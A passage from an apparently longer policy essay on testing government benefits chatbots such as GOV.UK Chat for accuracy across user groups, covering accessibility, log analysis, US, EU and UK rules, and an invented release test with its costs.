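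The pilots were big enough for such a comparison. If only a tenth of the web pilot's questions had come from people who read with difficulty, that would have been about 2,400 questions, six times the 385 needed for a margin of error of 3 points. A few optional questions at sign-up would have been enough to identify these users. The team has a good reason to collect little personal data, since people worried about their benefits may not want to tell the government how well they read. But without that data, nobody can tell whether the 90% figure holds for people who read with difficulty.

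The team tested the app with assistive technology. Ian Murray, a minister in the department, told Parliament in February 2026 that its new products are designed and tested to meet WCAG 2.2 at level AA (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*, 2026). But the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility statement for the GOV.UK app*, reviewed in August, rates the app only partially compliant. On Android, people using an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers, so they could not open the links that users are told to check. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* had reported this fault at the launch in May, and the team planned to fix it by September.

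### The case for release and the charities' doubts

The team's best argument for GOV.UK Chat is that people who would ask a chatbot anyway are better off with a more accurate one. According to Ofcom figures quoted in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), 54% of UK adults now use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. The team says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

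Josephine McCartney, who runs the children's charity The Childhood Trust, partly agrees. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, she says that someone who didn't know how to get child benefit or housing support would probably ask Google's AI. She also thinks a chatbot might spare people some of the stigma of asking about benefits.

The case is weaker when the alternative is GOV.UK itself. DSIT reported that users in the web pilot research found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the site, but only comparable to its search box. Users valued its ability to combine several pages in one answer. That might help a new parent whose entitlements come from three departments, but it also hides the pages that spell out the conditions.

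The charity staff worry mostly about people the chatbot will not reach. McCartney points out that it works only in English and that some people have no smartphone. Lizzie Cho, chief executive of the London charity Nova New Opportunities, expects it to help people with higher literacy who trust the system and to exclude people in the most urgent need. Many of the people she works with fear that the government will misuse their data and that this could affect their benefits. Her colleague Matthew Barnett thinks the change will deepen distrust among people with very low digital literacy unless someone sits down with them first.

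The phone requirement is probably the weakest of these objections, since the app runs on devices as old as the iPhone 8. The objection about language is much stronger. The staff offered no figures and were predicting how people they know would react. The pilots can't confirm or refute those predictions, because the team didn't publish results for the people in question. The team's plans suggest that it sees some of the problem. The first improvement listed in the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, is helping people ask their first question, especially those with little or no experience of AI.

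Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK says he would be concerned if the chatbot answered questions about entitlements or put people off claiming. It is already meant to answer such questions. The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, gives "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" as an example and promises that retirees won't need digital expertise. Policy in Practice estimates that about £24 billion in support goes unclaimed each year. A good chatbot could reduce that figure, but one that wrongly told people they didn't qualify would add to it without anyone noticing.

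### Conversations that only look finished

Atlanta's 311 service takes reports of potholes, missed rubbish collections and other non-emergency problems. Its chatbot, launched in 2023, is scripted and matches keywords. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, interviewed 16 people, mostly residents and community leaders, and watched them use the chatbot. They also read 144 comments from the city's survey of chatbot users.

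Several of their findings would look like successes in the city's records, which would show a case opened, a question answered or a report closed. One person had a problem with a sidewalk, but the chatbot would open a case only if they called it a street. Another asked about the new procedure for business licences, received a link to general information and had to phone 311. A city official explained that the case software closes chatbot reports automatically at a set deadline, even if nobody has done the work.

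Other failures came from the chatbot's question "In which city?" People typed "Atlanta", meaning the metropolitan area, which contains 140 municipalities, but the chatbot needed the municipality responsible for the street. Trouble entering a location stopped people from reporting their problem in 10 of the interviews and 8 of the survey comments.

One participant files reports for neighbours who text her because they don't use technology as much. The log would record only her, a capable user, and not the neighbours who couldn't manage the chatbot themselves. The study probably understates such difficulties, because most participants took an interest in civic affairs and 11 of the 16 had used 311 more than five times. By 2024 the chatbot handled only 2.58% of the city's 311 requests, so almost all requests still came through other channels.

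The misunderstanding was more serious with Wanda, the virtual assistant for New York State's WIC programme, which helps pregnant women, new mothers and young children with food. Nearly half of Wanda's users believed they were starting an application, according to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*. Code for America, a nonprofit that worked on the service, doesn't say how many users that figure is based on. If it is roughly right, a mother could answer Wanda's questions, receive only correct information, and then wait weeks for a decision on an application she never made.

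The state and Code for America piloted a live chat so that Wanda could pass people to a human. But local agencies run WIC in New York, and the state's advisers could not see those agencies' systems, so they often had to refer people elsewhere. The partners dropped the live chat and improved Wanda and the website instead. A test that checked only whether the handoff connected would have missed this problem, so it is better to test whether the adviser can settle the matter.

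*Gap in user understanding*, an account of a chatbot pilot on an Australian government website, is probably a composite or an invented illustration, so it shouldn't count as evidence that such a pilot took place. In the account, an agency builds a chatbot without consulting the public, frontline staff or diversity advocates. During the pilot, the chatbot can't recognise diverse accents, is hard for people with low digital literacy to use, and gives a vague answer when someone asks why they have to provide a document. The account names no agency, gives no dates or figures, and is labelled "Scenario 4" in its heading. It also describes what citizens "could feel" rather than what any of them reported.

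### What logs can show

A log is the stored record of what people typed and what the chatbot replied. The team keeps GOV.UK Chat's for 12 months, and automatic monitoring flags possible problems for staff to review. Three patterns in a log can point to trouble, though each also has an innocent explanation:

| Pattern | Possible trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: the user asks the same thing in other words | The reply missed the point, or the user couldn't follow it | The user is comparing two situations |
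| Abandonment: the user leaves after a reply | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |
| Repeat contact: the user comes back, or phones, about the same matter | The first answer was wrong | Something has changed since |

Live use of GOV.UK Chat shows how hard abandonment is to interpret. The chatbot opened without publicity on 26 March 2026, and by its official launch in mid-May about 7,800 people had asked 15,000 questions. They averaged just under two questions each, compared with more than four in the app pilot. Perhaps people with a real question got their answer and left, while testers in the pilot kept trying things out, or perhaps many people tried the chatbot once and gave up. The team reports that it answered as well as it did in the pilot, but this doesn't explain why people stopped asking.

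Repeat contact is more informative but harder to measure. The agency has to link a chat to a later phone call, often to a different department, and people it has told not to share personal details may object to that link. The call can also come months after the chat. For example, a pensioner who wrongly keeps a heating payment has no reason to call until the tax bill arrives.

Some people who get a wrong answer leave no sign of it in the records. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs among users. Some thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked badly, some thought it couldn't be wrong because it came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would spot any mistake. A person in the first group may keep rewording the question until an answer seems to fit. People in the other two groups have no reason to reword the question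 or open the links. Even after the team rewrote its warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate.

Ranking groups of users by their logs can put them in the wrong order. In the invented example used earlier, the chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong for each group. Group A notices 60 of the errors and group B notices 10. Suppose everyone who notices an error rephrases, complains or phones, and everyone else leaves satisfied. The log then contains 60 signs of trouble from group A and 10 from group B, and the satisfaction scores are 94% and 99%. A manager using these figures would improve the answers to group A's questions first, although group B loses far more money.

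Experts can measure the error rate by marking a random sample of conversations, without relying on users to notice mistakes, but they can't recover facts that nobody typed. If a pensioner doesn't mention having a tenant, for example, an expert can't learn that from the log. The team's interviews and diaries could have revealed such facts, but only about the 15 people who kept diaries and the others the team observed.

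### People who never reach the chatbot

GOV.UK Chat's log includes only people who have a suitable phone, the app, a GOV.UK One Login account and enough confidence to opt in and type a question. The 7,800 people who used the chatbot before the launch were about 1.4% of the app's registered users. Most of the rest had probably not heard of it, but anyone who tried to get in and failed would also be missing from the log.

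When the Government Digital Service (2025) published its plans for the chatbot, members of the public left 19 comments under the article. Eighteen asked for help with the writer's own affairs, such as changing a phone number or cancelling a visa application. At least seven of these were about signing in, proving identity or getting an app to work. The team replied to most with a link to a contact page. The remaining comment came from someone invited to test the chatbot, who reported being unable to answer the survey because the feedback link led back to the chat.

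Blog comments are a haphazard sample, but these commenters had a problem with a government service and could not find anyone to ask. A satisfaction survey inside the app won't reach people who can't sign in. When a reader asked under the launch announcement what was available to people without a smartphone, and whether there were figures on digital exclusion, the team pointed to the website and gave no figures.

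Testers can look for missing users in the places where those people already go for help. Nova runs workshops where staff sit down with people and explain how the NHS app works. An agency could offer its chatbot at similar sessions to anyone with a suitable question, and record how many people reached a first reply, where the others stopped, and what each person believed the answer was.

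## What the rules require and what a full test adds

GOV.UK Chat's team could have measured accuracy separately for people who have difficulty reading, but nothing explicitly required it to. Under most rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an agency can release a chatbot without knowing how often it misleads any particular group.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

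The main US rule on testing is a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using it if they can't meet the requirements. The memo binds only federal agencies, so it didn't apply to MyCity or the state SNAP chatbots.

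AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. Agencies must presume that this includes AI used to decide applications for critical benefits, and some machine translation. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably isn't high-impact, because if a pensioner keeps a heating payment due to a wrong answer, the decision is the pensioner's rather than the agency's. The basic definition doesn't specify whose decision counts, so an agency could read it to include users' decisions, but the list of presumed uses refers to agency decisions. America.gov may fall into a presumed category once people can complete applications through it, which is due in early 2027.

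OMB's AI requirements don't cover scripted chatbots, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. That probably exempts the IRS collection chatbot.

When the duty does apply, tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model must either query the model and examine its replies, or have the supplier run the agency's test data and return the results. OMB sets no sample size or pass mark and doesn't ask for results by user group. Agencies must consider unlawful discrimination, but they can do that without measuring accuracy at all. M-25-21 replaced OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had required agencies to check AI that affected people's rights for significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

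Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them and people can opt in or out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would unacceptably hinder critical work.

Agencies also decide for themselves which systems are high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, while the Department of Veterans Affairs classified 59% of its uses that way. HHS decided that another 13 uses were not high-impact even though they were on OMB's list of uses presumed to be. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the department seemed to be using the "principal basis" wording as a workaround. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports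 that the personnel agency has taken a similar view of some AI used in hiring.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch off their high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some missed the deadline and that the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified systems as not high-impact. Waivers were rare, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier.

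### Accessibility rules

In 2024 the US Justice Department required the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The rule covers content provided through contractors, so it also applies to a chatbot that a city buys from a supplier. Four days before the first deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both deadlines by a year. Governments serving at least 50,000 people now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller governments and special districts have until 26 April 2028.

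The Justice Department first sought comments on web rules in 2010. In 2024 it rejected longer deadlines because they would shut disabled people out of online services, but it later extended the deadlines after universities' associations and a federal office for small business described shortages of staff and money. HHS has a similar rule for organisations it funds. At the time of the extension, that rule still required compliance by May 2026 or May 2027, depending on the number of employees, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*. Federal agencies' own websites come under section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which uses an older version of WCAG.

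In the European Union, the Web Accessibility Directive requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible. The technical standard behind it incorporates WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Public bodies must publish an accessibility statement, and national authorities check samples of sites. The newer European Accessibility Act mainly covers products and consumer services such as banking and online shops.

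These rules apply to the chat window and how it presents text. A city could comply without testing the chatbot with any disabled people, and a misleading "No" would pass if the message were well labelled.

### Language rules

The strictest US translation rule covers health programmes. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights or benefits, accuracy is essential, or the source text is complex or technical. Almost any answer about who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, meets at least one of these conditions.

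A chatbot that drafts answers in English and then translates them, as Canada's AI Answers does for French, would need a translator to review each translation, which is hardly possible in a live conversation. If the chatbot writes directly in Spanish, there is no English text to translate, and the agency could argue that the rule doesn't apply. That reading would give agencies a reason to choose the design that is harder for English-speaking staff to check. A general duty to provide accurate language help might still cover both designs, but nothing in the regulation requires agencies to measure accuracy by language.

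A chatbot that is open to everyone but less accurate in Spanish would usually be unintentional discrimination. According to the National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2024), a 2001 Supreme Court decision limited individuals' lawsuits under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act to intentional discrimination, but agencies could still act on unintentional discrimination. HHS gave up that power in a 2026 rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers. Evidence that a chatbot is less accurate in one language is therefore less useful in a complaint to HHS than it was before the rule.

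Federal agencies have been moving away from languages other than English. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order on access for people with limited English (Slator, *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*). That July, the Department of Justice announced an effort to minimise "non-essential multilingual services" (*Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order*). New guidance on 12 November 2026 told agencies to "strive to operate solely in English" (Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026) and encouraged them to phase out multilingual materials (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration directs federal agencies to move to English-only, ditch foreign-language materials*, 2026). The public can comment until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo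 About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

The order doesn't release state and local health departments and other recipients of federal money from their language duties, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses. But America.gov may now drop Spanish and French. If it did, nobody would need to test them, and many people who would have used them would type in English instead.

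### The EU AI Act and the UK equality duty

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring results by group. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Their technical documentation must give their accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" they are meant for. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules is probably not high-risk, but one that asks about income and then tells the person they qualify might be. For other chatbots, the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

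Even the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses, including benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This duty doesn't mention testing, but in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached it by never trying to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's wish to keep its training data secret as an excuse.

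An agency that releases a chatbot without checking how well it works for disabled people could face a similar claim. The argument is weaker for people with poor literacy or little money, because neither is a protected characteristic. Limited English isn't one either, but it is closely linked to nationality and ethnic origin, which are.

| Rule | Applies to | Must the agency test the answers? | Results by user group? |
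|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | Yes | No |
| US web accessibility rule | State and local governments, from April 2027 | No | No |
| US health translation rule | Health programmes with federal funding | No, but a translator must review critical machine translation | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, from December 2027 for benefits | Yes | Yes, in the technical documentation |
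| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public bodies' websites and apps | No | No |
| UK equality duty | Public authorities | Not explicitly | Not explicitly, but ignoring possible bias can be unlawful |

### Published evaluation frameworks

Voluntary frameworks could fill the gap, but the best-known ones for government chatbots mostly describe features of the system. *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery* (Papadopoulos, Alexopoulos and Charalabidis, 2025) proposes fifteen criteria, including error handling, legal compliance, multilingual support and accessibility, and rates four types of chatbot on them: rule-based, retrieval-based, generative, and a hybrid of the last two. The hybrid, which works much like GOV.UK Chat, came out as the most balanced.

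The ratings are the researchers' judgements about types of chatbot, so they can help an agency decide what to build but can't show how a particular chatbot treats its users. A chatbot could support Spanish and still get far more wrong in Spanish than in English. The Government Digital Service's six criteria for GOV.UK Chat apply to actual answers, but none of them concerns who is asking.

NIST's voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is an exception. It suggests that organisations measure a system's performance across demographic groups, including the quality of service each group gets, but lets them choose the groups, sample sizes and pass marks.

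### A release test for an invented benefits chatbot

Suppose an agency has built a generative chatbot that answers benefits questions in English and Spanish. The thresholds, results and times below are invented, but the sample sizes come from the earlier formulas. The agency tests it with five groups: confident readers of English, people who read English with difficulty, people with limited English who write in English, people who write in Spanish, and people who use a screen reader or dictate.

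Advisers first write 385 everyday situations, each with a reference answer. Each group has 77 people. A moderator describes five situations aloud to each person, who types questions about them. Every situation goes to all five groups, so no group gets harder questions, and the 385 reference answers cover all 1,925 replies. Two experts mark each reply for accuracy and completeness, and a third settles disagreements.

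The chatbot fails for a group if it gets fewer than 340 of that group's 385 questions right. A score of 340 is 88.3%, and the margin of error is about 3.2 points, so the true accuracy is probably above 85%. The agency sets a minimum for each group instead of a maximum gap between groups because the agency could close a gap by making the chatbot worse for confident readers.

Advisers then write 300 high-stakes questions, 60 for each group, about things like evictions, appeal deadlines and overpayments. Release stops if even one reply contains a severe error, meaning one that could make somebody lose a home, a benefit or the right to appeal. If the test finds no severe errors, the rule of three implies that the severe error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1% overall and 5% for any one group.

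The agency must write new questions after each failure and limit the number of attempts. Given ten attempts, even with fresh questions each time, a chatbot that makes severe errors on 1% of questions would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Next, the people who wrote the questions return for a seeded-error session. Each sees 15 answers, five of them wrong in the same ways as the chatbot's real errors, and says what they would do. Testers multiply the chatbot's error rate by the share of errors the group missed. If more than 8 in 100 replies are both wrong and unnoticed, the chatbot fails for that group. The chatbot must be more accurate to pass for a group that notices fewer errors.

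| Group | Right answers out of 385 | Accuracy | Errors noticed | Wrong and unnoticed, per 100 replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident readers of English | 358 | 93.0% | 55% | 3.2 | Pass |
| Read English with difficulty | 350 | 90.9% | 20% | 7.3 | Pass |
| Limited English, writing in English | 343 | 89.1% | 15% | 9.3 | Fail |
| Writing in Spanish | 331 | 86.0% | 25% | 10.5 | Fail |
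| Screen reader or dictation | 352 | 91.4% | 45% | 4.7 | Pass |

Overall, the chatbot got 1,734 of 1,925 questions right, or 90%, the same as the headline figure for GOV.UK Chat. An agency that looked only at the average would probably release it.

The accuracy rule alone would have caught the Spanish problem but missed the other one. The unnoticed-error figures are less precise than the accuracy scores. The 9.3 is an estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.6 to 12, so the third group might be within the limit. The agency has to decide in advance how to treat that uncertainty, and here it has decided to count it against the chatbot.

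Four more parts complete the test:

- **Sessions with disabled people.** Eight screen reader users, eight people who dictate or use only a keyboard, and eight with impaired memory or a learning disability each try to complete real tasks. Release stops if a fault prevents any of them from asking a question, getting through the whole answer or reaching an adviser.
- **Simulated conversations.** Twenty profiles like Ana's each run 50 times. Testers compare the simulated users with 100 conversations recorded in the writing sessions and rewrite the profiles if real people leave out deciding facts much more often. A severe error that an adviser confirms stops release, but a clean run can't make up for a failure elsewhere.
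- **Handoff.** The chatbot must offer an adviser when someone asks for one, rephrases a question twice, or still hasn't given a deciding fact after the chatbot has asked for it. Staff try 50 handoffs at busy times. Release stops unless at least 45 reach somebody who can see the conversation and settle the matter correctly.
- **Monitoring.** After launch, experts mark 100 conversations a month from each group, using people who have agreed to say which group they belong to. One month gives a margin of about 6 points, and four months together give about 3. The agency switches off any topic with a confirmed severe error, and repeats the high-stakes questions whenever the model or the rules change.

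### What the test costs

| Work | Time allowed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 385 situations and reference answers | 40 minutes each | 257 |
| Writing sessions with 385 people | 45 minutes each | 289 |
| Marking 1,925 replies twice | 6 minutes per marker | 385 |
| Settling disagreements on 15% of replies | 10 minutes each | 48 |
| Writing and marking 300 high-stakes questions | 50 minutes each in total | 250 |
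| Seeded-error sessions with 385 people | 75 minutes each | 481 |
| Sessions with 24 disabled people | 2.5 hours each, for two staff | 120 |
| Simulated conversations | Profiles, comparison and review | 100 |
| 50 handoff trials | 30 minutes each | 25 |
| Total | | 1,955 |

That is a little over a year's work for one person, or between six and seven weeks for a team of eight. At £40 an hour it costs about £78,000, not including recruiting and paying participants. Recruiting 77 people who use a screen reader or dictation may be the slowest part, and agencies could share that group. Monitoring adds 100 hours of marking a month, so a year of it costs more than half as much as the release test.

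Experts spend about 433 hours marking the 1,925 replies, a little over a fifth of the total hours. A language model could save only some of that time, because experts would still have to mark a good part of the Spanish replies to check the automated marker. Sessions with people take 890 hours, and no model can replace them.

### Whether testing delays a useful service

A drawback of testing is that people go without help in the meantime, and how much they lose depends on the group. Suppose that half of those who get a right answer would have found it elsewhere, and that errors people notice do them no harm. Then of every 100 questions asked in Spanish, about 43 produce a real gain and 10.5 produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. Early release does more harm than good if an unnoticed error does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer the person would not otherwise have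 found does good. For confident readers of English, the threshold is about 15 times. At a ratio of eight, a delay would protect Spanish speakers but hurt confident readers of English.

The agency can therefore release the chatbot in parts. It can hold back the Spanish version until it passes, but it can't hold back the English version only for people with limited English, because it can't reliably recognise them. Instead, it could check which topics their 42 wrong answers concern. If 20 concern overpayments and earnings, sending those two topics to advisers would cut unnoticed wrong answers from 9.3 to about 5 per 100 questions, and the agency could release the English version for all other topics. Spanish speakers may use the English version while the Spanish one is held back, so testers should check what happens when they do.

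The test can also block a good chatbot. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 90% for every group would reach the 340 mark for any one group about 88% of the time, but for all five only about 54% of the time. At a true accuracy of 92%, it would pass for all five about 99% of the time. An agency that finds this too strict can mark more answers, which takes more time, or accept a lower minimum, which puts users at greater risk of wrong answers.

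A stronger objection to waiting is that people will ask a consumer chatbot in the meantime and get worse answers, as GOV.UK Chat's team argues. The agency can check this by putting the same 1,925 messages to a popular consumer chatbot, which would take about 433 more hours of marking. If its own chatbot is more accurate for every group, the case for waiting is weaker, but people may still act on an official error that they would have doubted elsewhere. Some GOV.UK Chat users thought an answer couldn't be wrong if it came from GOV.UK.

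Staff shortages are the most serious difficulty. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. Writing and marking the questions takes about 940 hours of expert time, and the experts are often the same people who answer the phones. In that time they could take 3,760 calls of 15 minutes each. Losing those hours might barely affect a national helpline, but it would noticeably affect a county office.

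An agency that can't run the whole test should start with the high-stakes questions. They take 250 hours, and a bad chatbot is likely to fail them on the first day. One question about housing vouchers would probably have been enough to stop MyCity. Small agencies could also share situations and reference answers for rules they have in common, such as the federal parts of SNAP, and write new ones only for their local rules.
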